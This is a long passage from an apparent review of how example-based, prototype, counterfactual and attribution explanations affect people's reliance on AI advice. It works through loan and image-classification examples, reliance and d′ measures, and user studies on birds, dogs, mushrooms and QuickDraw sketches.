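# Example-based, prototype and counterfactual explanations for people who decide with AI advice

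## The explanation formats and how their effect on decisions is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person, the decision-maker, makes the final decision. For example, a bank's model recommends refusing a loan and a loan officer decides whether to refuse it, or a program classifies a skin lesion as malignant and a dermatologist decides whether to take a biopsy. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside experts. It gives the usual reasons for this: a human expert can answer legally and ethically for a decision, and rules such as the European AI Act call for human oversight where the stakes are high. The decision-maker has to notice when the advice is wrong, which is difficult.

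Developers often attach an explanation to the advice to make that job easier. The explanation may be a feature attribution, which scores or highlights the parts of the input that counted for or against the AI's answer. It may instead be a similar past case, a typical case, a training case that shaped the model, or an altered version of the case at hand. Any of these could help or harm. An explanation that makes no sense may expose a wrong answer, but people may also read explanations as a general sign of competence and accept more advice, good or bad (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*).

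### One loan application in every format

A very small model is enough to show the formats side by side. It scores loan applications by the formula

score = 0.05 × income in thousands + 0.5 × years in the job − 0.8 × late payments − 3

and recommends approval at 0 or more. An applicant earns 40,000, has spent two years in the job and has made one late payment. The score is 2 + 1 − 0.8 − 3 = −0.8, so the AI recommends refusal.

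A feature attribution requires a reference case to compare the applicant with. Here it is the average applicant, who earns 55,000, has spent four years in the job, has no late payments and scores 1.75. Multiplying each difference by its weight gives −0.75 for income, −1.0 for years in the job and −0.8 for the late payment. These add up to the 2.55-point gap between the two scores, and the short time in the job contributes most. The ranking depends on the reference case. If the average applicant had also spent two years in the job, that item would have contributed nothing.

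A nearest-neighbour example is the stored case closest to the current one by a chosen distance measure. Here it might be a past borrower who earned 42,000, had two years in the job and one late payment, and repaid the loan. A prototype represents a whole class, so the prototype of a refused applicant might earn 32,000 and have one year in the job and two late payments. An influential training case is the one whose removal would most change the AI's answer on this application. It need not resemble the applicant, and could be a borrower with a high income, twelve years in the job and four late payments who defaulted. Retraining without that borrower might cut the penalty for a late payment from 0.8 to 0.6, which would raise the applicant's score to −0.6. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the application that would get a different answer. For example, with no late payment,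 the same applicant would score exactly 0 and the AI would recommend approval.

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey of explanations that use real cases from the training data, also covers semi-factuals, which are cases that differ from the present one but get the same answer. For example, this applicant would still be refused with the average income of 55,000, at a score of −0.05. The survey excludes invented cases because it holds that users need plausible ones, so its counterfactuals are real cases with a different answer. Researchers also distinguish examples by class. Normative examples come from the class in question, here other refused applicants, and show what its members usually look like. Comparative examples come from other classes but resemble the present case, such as approved applicants with nearly the same file.

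To find the closest case, someone has to decide how to weigh different features, such as how many thousands of income count as much as one year in a job. For images and text, systems usually measure distance in an embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a case. Clinicians use the same technique in similar-case retrieval, searching an archive for past cases with known outcomes that resemble their patient's.

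The AI's refusal is wrong if this applicant would have repaid, and the formats differ in the evidence they give about that. Anyone who has the application and the formula can work out the attribution and the counterfactual by hand. A neighbour's repayment can't be worked out this way, and it gives a little evidence about borrowers of this kind. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that explanations could convey how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth, whereas the common attribution methods describe only the AI's decision rule. By that reasoning, examples may have an advantage over attributions, but only when the screen shows the neighbour's real outcome.

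### Reliance and complementary performance

Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors, case by case. Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Suppose a loan officer alone decides correctly in 65% of cases, the AI alone in 85%, and the two together in 80%. The advice raises the officer's accuracy by 15 percentage points, but there is no complementary performance because the AI alone is still more accurate.

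Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by taking two decisions from each person, one before the advice and one after it. They discard the cases in which the first decision and the advice agree, since an observer cannot tell whether someone who keeps an answer is relying on the AI or on their own judgement. Two ratios describe the rest:

- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
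- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

A person who always defers to the AI scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A person who never defers scores 0 and 1, and a person who relies on the AI perfectly scores 1 on both.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted to show how strongly and in which direction. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that its advice was right half the time. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from about 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which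 was not significant. Final accuracy was 56% with highlighting and 54% without. The researchers call reliance appropriate only when the ratios are high enough to produce complementary performance, and neither group met that standard.

People in the group without highlighting switched in 30% of the cases where switching was right and in 28% of the cases where it was wrong. They usually kept their own answer, and the quality of the advice made almost no difference. The researchers' interpretation of the 72% in this group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice is therefore doubtful.

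### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two things that this example mixes up. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to the oversight of AI, and Berger and colleagues used their approach for advice-taking. Discrimination, or d′ ("d prime"), is how well a person separates right from wrong AI answers:

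d′ = z(acceptance rate when the AI is right) − z(acceptance rate when the AI is wrong)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, whether the rate is 10% or 90%. The criterion c measures readiness to accept advice. It is minus half the sum of the z values of the two acceptance rates, so it is negative for people who tend to accept and positive for people who tend to reject.

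Accuracy alone cannot show which of the two an explanation has changed. The following invented numbers describe a yes-or-no task, so rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate when the AI is right | 95% | 85% |
| Acceptance rate when the AI is wrong | 60% | 20% |
| Correct decisions in 100 when the AI is right in 80 | 84 | 84 |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.88 |
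| c | −0.95 | −0.10 |
| Correct decisions in 100 when the AI is right in 60 | 73 | 83 |

When the AI is good, people make equally many correct decisions with either format. Users of format A do so largely by accepting the AI's advice, which works as long as the advice is mostly right. If the AI gets worse and people keep behaving as before, users of format A make 11 fewer correct decisions per 100, while users of format B make one fewer.

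For the group averages in the hotel-review experiment, the formula gives a d′ of about 0.04 without highlighting and about 0.23 with it. Highlighting may therefore have helped people discriminate slightly better between right and wrong advice, which they could barely do without it, while also making them more willing to switch. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from colonoscopy to deepfake detection. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.43 and a strong reluctance to change their answers. In the four datasets where the AI's advice also came with explanations, discrimination showed no clear overall pattern.

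d′ depends heavily on which cases are counted. If a loan officer never looks at the advice and decides correctly 70% of the time, then over all cases the officer will seem to accept 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, which gives a respectable d′ of 1.05. Counting only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's removes this effect. But in a yes-or-no task, the person's first answer is wrong whenever they disagree with a correct AI, so the measure then partly reflects whether people can tell that their first answer was unreliable.

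Guo and colleagues have a different objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of disagreements and the decision-maker has no information that separates its good answers from its bad ones. The best policy is to accept every time, yet a fifth of those acceptances will count as overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare the decision-maker with an ideal one who has the same information. Reliance loss is how much worse this ideal decision-maker performs when they must follow the AI as often as the real person did, but on the best-chosen cases, than when they can choose how often to follow it. This loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the remaining gap between that restricted ideal and the real person, and it comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

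Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reanalyse a well-known experiment with questions from an American law-school admission test. The experimenters had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of the loss, nearly all of which came from poor discrimination. Fitting the ideal decision-maker to the experiment's own data makes it look too good and so inflates that loss, but the conclusion held under a more cautious estimate. If it holds more widely, explanations that only raise or lower trust will do little to improve decisions.

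Readiness can also change while accuracy does not. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of sixteen words. Overall accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ between people who received AI recommendations and those who worked alone. But people with recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, and the estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues. The experiment supports treating readiness and sensitivity as separate quantities, but its d′ measures how well people detected themes, not how well they spotted bad advice.

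### What participants have to do

Experiments on explanations give participants different tasks. Some ask participants to accept or reject the AI's answer. Others ask them to make their own decision after seeing the advice, and often an initial one before seeing it. Still others ask them to predict the AI's answer, regardless of whether it is correct.

Being able to predict an AI's output does not necessarily help people make decisions, because the two tasks require different knowledge. A loan officer who learns from attributions that each late payment lowers the score by 0.8 points can predict the AI's next refusal without error and still not know whether that applicant would repay. Accepting or rejecting the AI's advice is closer to a real decision, and with only two options it is equivalent to one, since rejecting one option means choosing the other. With two hundred bird species, a participant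 may see from the examples that the AI's label is wrong but be unable to name the right one.

People also attend to explanations differently when they predict an AI's answer than when they make their own decision. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and explained its answer with either four similar plates or a list of ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people answered the question themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations. Those predicting the AI's answer did equally well with both formats and preferred the plates. Those making their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists, but when the advice was wrong they did better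 with the plates (63% correct against 48%). Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort, because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it and take the advice when they make their own decision.

In their third study, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Their preferences resembled those of the predictors, presumably because talking made them attend to the explanations. Schemmer's ratios require people to decide once before they see the advice, which may have a similar effect. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had to decide before seeing the recommendation made the most accurate final decisions. Recording a first answer therefore probably makes people more careful than they would be at work with the advice already on the screen.

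That design, in which participants decide both before and after seeing the advice, is now standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, on tasks that included loan approval. Twenty used this design. Sixteen reported accuracy, thirteen overreliance and only eight underreliance; ten used relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. The metrics listed in the review do not include d′, so readers usually have to derive discrimination from other figures. Eleven of the experiments used feature-based explanations and six used examples.

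Studies that use the same terms can count cases differently. When the person and the AI both start out wrong and the final answer is wrong, the older approach counts the case as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. Denominators also differ. For example, a person might disagree with the AI 100 times and give up a correct answer in 10 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong. The formula that Raees and Papangelis give for overreliance divides by all 100 disagreements, so the rate is 10%. Dividing by only the 20 cases where the AI is wrong gives 50%.

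Twenty of the 22 experiments relied on laypeople or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI, so they provide limited evidence about professionals. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that clinicians seldom simply accept or reject a recommendation. They may follow part of it, or respond to a wrong AI diagnosis by ordering a test that improves the patient's care anyway. Similarly, a loan officer can ask for a guarantor. This objection is strongest when the AI's task is a small part of the job. Sivaraman and colleagues also warn against applying results from one AI role to another, such as from an AI that gives a second opinion to one that raises alerts at the bedside.

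## Nearest-neighbour examples in image classification experiments

Photographs suit experiments on nearest-neighbour examples because people can compare two pictures quickly and researchers know the right label. In most of the experiments below, participants see a photograph, a program's label for it, and similar photographs from the program's training data, then accept or reject the label.

### How a system selects the neighbours

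An image classifier is usually a neural network, which converts a photograph into numbers over many layers. The numbers from one of the last layers serve as the embedding. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the embedding has 2,048 numbers. Developers pass every training image through the network once and store its embedding. For a new photograph, the system computes the embedding, measures its distance to each stored one, and shows three to five of the closest training images from the class the AI predicted.

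The distance may be Euclidean, which is the length of the straight line between two embeddings, or cosine, which depends only on the angle between them. The choice can change which training image is nearest. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the new photograph's embedding were (3, 4). A training image at (6, 8) is in the same direction from the origin, so its cosine distance is 0, but its Euclidean distance is 5. Another at (4, 3) has a cosine distance of 0.04 and a Euclidean distance of about 1.4. The first is nearest by cosine distance and the second by Euclidean distance.

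A system can show nearest-neighbour examples from several classes or only from the class the AI predicted. If it shows only the predicted class, every example illustrates the AI's answer. If the AI labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the user sees the lorikeets that look most like that bee-eater. The user can spot the mistake from these examples only if even the closest lorikeets look unlike the bee-eater.

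In an ordinary classifier, the final layer of the network produces the answer and the system looks up the neighbours afterwards, so removing them would not change the answer. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier instead finds the k closest training images of any class and answers with the most common class among them. *Wrapper Boxes*, a paper on tracing predictions to training data, points out that such a system can show users exactly which examples produced the decision. It may still show only some of them. If 11 of 20 neighbours are lorikeets, the answer is "lorikeet" with 55% confidence, and a screen that shows five lorikeets leaves out the nine neighbours from other classes.

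### Neighbours compared with heatmaps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay users photographs with the AI's label and confidence score. About half of the users judged pictures from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and the others judged pictures of 120 dog breeds. Some saw only the label and score. Others also saw a heatmap or the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class, which the system looked up after the decision. One type of heatmap was Grad-CAM, a feature attribution method that colours the regions that most strongly supported the network's label.

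On ImageNet, users shown nearest neighbours judged 76.08% of the labels correctly, compared with 72.58% for users shown Grad-CAM and 72.44% for users shown only the confidence score. The advantage over Grad-CAM was statistically significant. On dog breeds, neighbours lowered accuracy to 57.20%, from 61.71% with only the confidence score.

These totals come from an unusual mix of photographs. The AI had labelled a third of them correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the AI fail. The AI was therefore wrong two-thirds of the time, and a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs. A format that leads people to accept more labels does badly in such a test, even if it helps them with a normal AI.

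For the unaltered photographs, the researchers also reported accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, which is enough to calculate d′, the measure of discrimination.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, confidence score only | 86% | 39% | 1.34 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 89% | 41% | 1.47 |
| ImageNet, three neighbours | 89% | 37% | 1.58 |
| Dogs, confidence score only | 75% | 58% | 0.47 |
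| Dogs, Grad-CAM | 78% | 61% | 0.50 |
| Dogs, three neighbours | 80% | 67% | 0.39 |

On ImageNet, neighbours seem to have helped people accept more of the AI's right answers and slightly fewer of its wrong ones. On dogs, they made people accept more of both, probably because most people can recognise a lorikeet or a cauldron after seeing three examples but cannot tell a Gordon setter from a similar mountain dog. When the AI confuses two such breeds, the closest examples of the wrong breed look convincing.

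Nguyen and colleagues (2021) then estimated how each group would have done if right and wrong answers had been as frequent as they are in the original datasets. For dogs, the order reversed, and users shown neighbours came first at 82.88%. A simple rule that accepts the label whenever the confidence score is high enough reached 81.14%, and the other groups scored below that. Most of the reversal comes from the 71% of dog photographs on which the AI was both right and highly confident, where neighbours raised acceptance of its answers from 87% to 97%. On ImageNet, users shown the confidence score reached 84.79%. Users shown neighbours scored about four points higher, and those shown the best heatmap did about as well as the neighbours group.

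Neighbours helped least when the AI was wrong and highly confident, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake. In these cases, users who saw neighbours rejected 45% of the incorrect labels for ImageNet photographs, compared with 43% for users who saw only the confidence score. When the AI was wrong with low confidence, the figures were 89% and 79%. Each percentage is based on only about a hundred judgements, so small differences mean little, but the pattern makes sense because the confidence score and the neighbours come from the same network. If the network confidently labels a photograph as a lorikeet, the photograph's nearest neighbours will also be lorikeets.

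The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who knew the explanation methods well. The six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.00%. So misunderstanding the heatmaps was probably not the only reason lay users did poorly with them, although 11 people are too few to settle this. The participants' expertise was in machine learning, so the result does not show how much the examples would help a dog expert.

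All participants, including those given no explanation, read a definition of the predicted class and saw three clear pictures of it before each question. The comparison therefore measures what examples similar to the photograph add to typical ones. Such examples might help people more if they would otherwise see no pictures.

### Matching parts of the image

A whole-image embedding mixes the subject with its surroundings. In one case, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier labelled an ibex as a parachute because the photograph contained a lot of cloud and blue sky. To reduce such errors, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that compare images part by part. The one that helped bird-watching users most, CHM-Corr, works as follows:

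1. It finds the 50 training images closest to the new photograph by their whole-image embeddings.
2. It divides the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches. For each patch, a second network finds the corresponding place in each of the 50 images, so that a beak lines up with a beak.
3. It ignores patches that contribute little to the overall similarity and scores each training image by its five best-matching pairs of patches.
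4. It ranks the 50 images again by this score and predicts the most common class among the top 20.

The user sees up to five training images from that class, with boxes around the matched patches. A related method, EMD-Corr, measures how similar all the patches are, then selects which ones to pair.

The researchers recruited 709 lay users for two experiments, one with ImageNet photographs and one with images of 200 bird species. Separate groups saw an ordinary classifier's label with no explanation, the plain neighbours of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or the patch-matched examples with or without boxes. Everyone saw a confidence score. In each group, half of the AI's answers were wrong.

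On bird images, users of plain neighbours rejected 33.22% of the wrong answers, compared with 41.22% for users with no explanation and 53.45% for users of CHM-Corr. Overall, the three groups judged 64.75%, 65.50% and 69.72% of the labels correctly, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) conclude that plain neighbours tend to fool users, while matched patches help them catch errors. For example, both classifiers gave one flycatcher photograph the same wrong species; all four users of plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three users of CHM-Corr rejected it. Plain neighbours also did badly with species that differ in small details, such as the California gull and the western gull.

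The researchers offer two explanations. Plain neighbours resemble the photograph as a whole, whether the label is right or wrong, and vary less among themselves than patch-matched examples do. Users may also doubt the AI when boxes fall on the background or an uninformative part of the bird.

### Discrimination or readiness to accept?

The published rates are enough to test whether matched patches improved people's judgement of the AI or only made them reject more of its answers. Half of the answers were right, so the plain-neighbour group's mean accuracy of 64.75% is the average of its acceptance rate for right answers and its rejection rate for wrong ones. The rejection rate was 33.22%, so the acceptance rate must have been 96.28%. The calculation for the group that saw patch-matched examples without boxes also uses that group's published overall acceptance rate. The last column applies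 each group's rates to an AI that is right 85% of the time, roughly the accuracy of these classifiers on the bird dataset. Everything in the table except the acceptance rates was calculated from the published figures, not measured in the experiment.

| Bird experiment | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c | Correct judgements if the AI is right in 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
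| No explanation | 89.9% | 58.8% | 1.05 | −0.75 | 82.6% |
| Plain neighbours | 96.3% | 66.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 | 86.8% |
| Patch-matched, with boxes (CHM-Corr) | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.17 | −0.50 | 81.1% |
| Patch-matched, without boxes | 92.7% | 61.2% | 1.17 | −0.87 | 84.6% |

Plain neighbours made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, as the more negative c indicates, but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the AI were right 85% of the time, users of plain neighbours would be the most accurate and users of CHM-Corr the least, the reverse of the order in the experiment. Only users of plain neighbours would score above the 85% achieved by accepting every label. The two formats would lead to equal accuracy if the AI were right about 66% of the time.

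The two patch-matched groups are the best comparison because they used the same classifier and the same kind of examples, and differed only in the boxes. The boxes raised accuracy in the experiment by four points but did not change d′. They apparently made people more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, which raises accuracy when half the answers are wrong. The same calculation for EMD-Corr gives a d′ of 1.04 with boxes and 1.09 without.

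Greater scepticism can still be useful. If an AI labels 100 birds and gets 85 right, users of CHM-Corr would accept about 7 of the wrong labels and reject 12 of the right ones, while users of plain neighbours would accept 10 wrong labels and reject 3 right ones. CHM-Corr is therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong label is at least about three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

There are several reasons for caution about the comparison between plain neighbours and the other formats:

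- Each classifier's users judged photographs drawn from that classifier's own successes and failures, so one group may have had easier pictures.
- The d′ of 1.35 is sensitive to small changes because acceptance of right answers was close to 100%. If it had been 94% instead of 96%, d′ would have been about 1.12.
- People may become less watchful when errors are rare, and the last column assumes that they behave as before.
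- Participants gave no first answer of their own, so d′ also reflects what they already knew about birds and what they learned from six pictures of the predicted species that everyone saw beforehand.

The ImageNet half of the study gives less support to neighbours than the 2021 experiment did. Users with no explanation judged 81.56% of the labels correctly, compared with 75.76% for users of plain neighbours and 77.23% for users of CHM-Corr. Discrimination was also slightly lower with plain neighbours than with no explanation (d′ of about 1.84 against 1.96). Nguyen and colleagues (2022) point out that the different photographs may account for some of this. In the earlier study, neighbours also accompanied the answers of a single classifier, whereas in the later one they came from a classifier with its own mistakes.

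The researchers also calculated what would happen if the AI decided alone whenever it was confident and people judged only the remaining photographs. On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy from 85.83% to 87.94%, which is complementary performance. But the group without explanations gained 2.5 points, as much as the CHM-Corr group, while the plain-neighbour group gained 1.3. On birds, the average gain was 0.02 points. Dividing the work this way seems to have mattered more here than the explanations.

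### Mushrooms and the effect of individual items

Eating a poisonous mushroom can be fatal, while leaving an edible one behind does little harm. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) sent 410 online participants on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that classified photographs. Participants who also saw explanations made better decisions than those who saw only the app's classification, and their trust was more appropriate. Neither extra information about how the AI worked nor prior knowledge of mushrooms or AI made a difference. The explanations combined heatmaps with examples, so the experiment could not show which helped.

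In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024), Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues tested the formats separately with 501 participants. One group saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, another saw nearest-neighbour examples, and a third saw concepts from network dissection, a technique that links parts of a network to visual features people can name. Nearest-neighbour examples improved the correctness of decisions the most. This result agrees with the 2021 ImageNet experiment, and most participants could not have relied on familiarity with the categories in this task.

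However, the effects varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations worked particularly well when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one. Neighbours that look different from the photograph can help people spot a wrong label, but they can also lead people to reject a correct one, for instance if the photograph shows a young or damaged specimen. Neighbours that look similar reassure people whether the label is right or wrong. The average result across mushrooms therefore depends on how often the neighbours support the correct judgement, as well as on how people use them. A different condition could have performed best in a test with more poisonous mushrooms that closely resemble edible species.

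### Neighbours that contradict the answer

If a system shows an image's nearest neighbours regardless of class, some may belong to a different class from the one the AI predicted. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested whether seeing such neighbours helps people anticipate the AI's errors. They asked 149 people to look at photographs, say whether each had to do with baseball, and predict whether a classifier would label it as baseball. Participants saw the classifier's answer after each photograph. Everyone completed a first block of 20 photographs without neighbours. In the next two blocks, one group also saw the four closest images of any class, which the researchers found by compressing an embedding of 4,096 numbers to a two-dimensional map.

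The groups started out equal. In the last block, people with neighbours correctly predicted an average of 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers and people without them 12.8, a clear statistical difference. People with neighbours did best when the neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier would choose and worse when few of them did, so they were evidently using the pictures. The practical benefit was small, though. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs, so anyone who could recognise baseball and always expected the classifier to be right would have scored about 14.

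Seeing neighbours also made people's own judgements less accurate. Participants without them recognised baseball correctly in about 98% of the photographs throughout. The other group began at 98.9% and fell to between 92% and 94% once the neighbours appeared. On one photograph, only 56% of that group answered correctly, against 99% of the people who saw it without neighbours. The researchers had deliberately chosen many photographs with neighbours from the other class, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Still, looking at an AI's examples may make decision-makers less able to correct it, and experiments cannot detect this if they record only whether someone accepts the AI's label.

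Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied the effect of explanations that do not match the AI's answer, including when that answer is right. Their 136 participants named the species of 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's advice. Half saw the three most similar training images, without species names, and half saw a generated description such as "a yellow belly". The researchers called a set of images correct if all three showed the species the AI predicted, and incorrect if at least two showed another species. Wrong advice therefore had a correct explanation when all three images showed the wrongly predicted species. Right and wrong advice came equally often with correct and incorrect explanations.

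A bird identification test divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. When the AI was right, mismatched images made non-experts less likely to switch from a wrong first answer to the AI's. Their relative AI reliance was 26 percentage points lower than with matching images, where all three showed the species the AI had named. The drop for experts was 16 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). When the AI was wrong, experts whose first answer was right kept it in 57% of cases with mismatched images, but in 29% with matching images. Non-experts showed no clear difference when the AI was wrong, as they could identify few of the birds unaided and so had few right answers to keep.

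Whether the text fitted the AI's answer had no significant effect on these measures. People seem to take three matching pictures as a direct sign that the AI is sure of its answer, and several participants said they found them more convincing. Someone who doesn't know the species can easily miss that a description gets the colour of a bird's head wrong. Text is not safer in general, however. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of 85 healthcare practitioners who read chest X-rays with AI advice, found significant overreliance with text explanations, and less when heatmaps accompanied the text.

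Experts who saw similar images achieved complementary performance, with an accuracy of about 55%. But the AI was easy to beat, because the experiment was designed so that it was right on only half of the birds. The design also removed any connection between matching images and correct advice, which can be strong in normal use. Figures from Nguyen and colleagues (2022) imply that their plain k-nearest-neighbour bird classifier was right on 99% of photographs when all 20 neighbours belonged to one species, and on about 43% when fewer than half belonged to the predicted species. The experts who were misled by three matching images were therefore relying on a cue that would usually have helped them.

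## Which classes the examples are drawn from

A system can measure the distance from a new photograph to every training image, but its designers must still decide which classes to draw examples from. They can use the class the AI predicted, classes it scored as less likely, or both. In the bird and dog experiments described above, users who saw only examples from the predicted class accepted many wrong labels.

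### One bunting, three sets of examples

In one case from *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a classifier misidentifies a photograph of a lazuli bunting as an indigo bunting. Its confidence is 57% for indigo bunting, 24% for blue grosbeak, 16% for lazuli bunting, 1% for Florida jay and close to zero for Tennessee warbler. If the bird is an adult male, it has a blue head, an orange breast and a white belly, whereas an adult male indigo bunting is blue all over.

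If the screen shows examples from only the predicted class, the user sees the five indigo buntings that look most like the photograph. A careful user may notice that none has an orange breast. But close matches, such as young males with patches of brown and white, make the mistake harder to see. A user who rejects the label still won't know what the bird is.

If the screen shows only rival classes, the user sees a grosbeak, a lazuli bunting, a jay and a warbler. The lazuli bunting matches, which gives the user both a reason to doubt the AI and the right name. But the user has no indigo bunting to compare it with, so a rival that looks fairly similar could lead the user to reject the AI's answer even when it is correct.

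With examples of both species, the user can compare indigo and lazuli buntings directly. But if the screen has room for only five pictures, each species gets one, and that one may show an unusual bird or an awkward angle. No selection of examples would help much if the photograph to be identified showed a female, because the females of both species are brown and look alike.

Examples from rival classes can reveal the right answer only if the true class is among those shown. For the bird classifier in *PCNN*, the true species came first in 85.86% of photographs, in the top two in 93.10% and in the top five in 97.48%. So when the classifier is wrong, the true species is the runner-up about half the time and somewhere in the top five about 82% of the time. In the other 18% of errors, examples drawn from the top five would all show the wrong species.

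If designers choose the nearest examples regardless of class, as Glasgow and colleagues did with baseball photographs, a mix of classes is a sign of a difficult case. But when the model is confidently wrong, the user usually sees no examples from other classes. Showing one image per class guarantees these alternatives, but the mix is then the same whether the model is right or wrong, so users have to judge by comparing the pictures.

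### Drawings that a recogniser failed to identify

The terms "normative examples" and "comparative examples" come from an experiment on QuickDraw, an online platform where people sketch an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, gave 1,150 users explanations made of drawings from the network's training data. The main results concern drawings the network failed to recognise.

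When the network failed to recognize someone's drawing of an avocado, the normative examples were other people's drawings of avocados. Microsoft's *Image recognition*, a page of design guidance that uses this case, describes them as the drawings from which the system learned what an avocado looks like. Comparative examples were drawings of other things that resembled the user's sketch, which might be pears or potatoes.

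Users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion of it. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised people.

A lower rating can be more accurate, for example when a user has learned that the network confuses avocados with potatoes. The normative examples raised ratings just after the network had made a mistake, possibly because they made the failure look reasonable or made people blame their own drawings.

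The experiment measured what people thought of the system, not whether they would accept its advice. They also had nothing to accept or reject, since they knew what they had drawn. The normative examples therefore came from the true class. A decision-maker checking advice does not know the true class, and designers can only offer typical cases of the class the AI predicted, which may be wrong.

### One image from each likely class

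Nguyen and colleagues (2023) call their selection method probable-class nearest neighbours. It works as follows:

1. The classifier gives every class a confidence score, and the system keeps the K classes with the highest scores.
2. Within each of these classes, it finds the training image closest to the new photograph by the Euclidean distance between their embeddings.
3. It shows the user these K images, one of which belongs to the predicted class.

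The same images can also improve the AI's own answers. The researchers trained a second network, the comparator, to score two photographs between 0 and 1 for whether they show the same class. Its training data included matching pairs and difficult non-matching pairs, which combined each training image with its closest lookalikes from other likely classes. For each of the classifier's ten most likely classes, the system multiplies the classifier's confidence by the comparator's score for the nearest image from that class. It then picks the class with the highest product.

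When the bird was a lazuli bunting, the comparator's scores were 0.00 for indigo bunting, 0.36 for grosbeak and 0.98 for lazuli bunting. The products are 0.57 × 0.00 = 0, 0.24 × 0.36 ≈ 0.09 and 0.16 × 0.98 ≈ 0.16. Lazuli bunting has the highest product, so the system changes its answer to the correct one.

This reweighting raised accuracy on birds from 85.83% to 88.59%. It raised a weaker bird classifier's accuracy more, from 62.81% to 74.59%. The largest gain was about three points for cars and about one point for dogs. The system took about seven times as long to run.

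Much of the improvement depends on training the comparator. Ranking the bird classifier's most likely species only by embedding similarity gave an accuracy of 60.20%, compared with 87.72% when ranking them only by the comparator's scores. The embedding distances used to select the neighbours are therefore poor at separating closely related species, which helps to explain why the nearest images of the wrong species can look so convincing.

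### Sixty people judging bird labels

The comparator's results show that images from rival classes contain enough information to correct some of the AI's errors. To test whether people can also use this information, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) recruited 60 lay users from their institution. Participants saw 30 photographs, each with the AI's label and five training images, and accepted or rejected each label. For 33 people, all five images came from the predicted species. The other 27 saw one image from each of the five most likely species.

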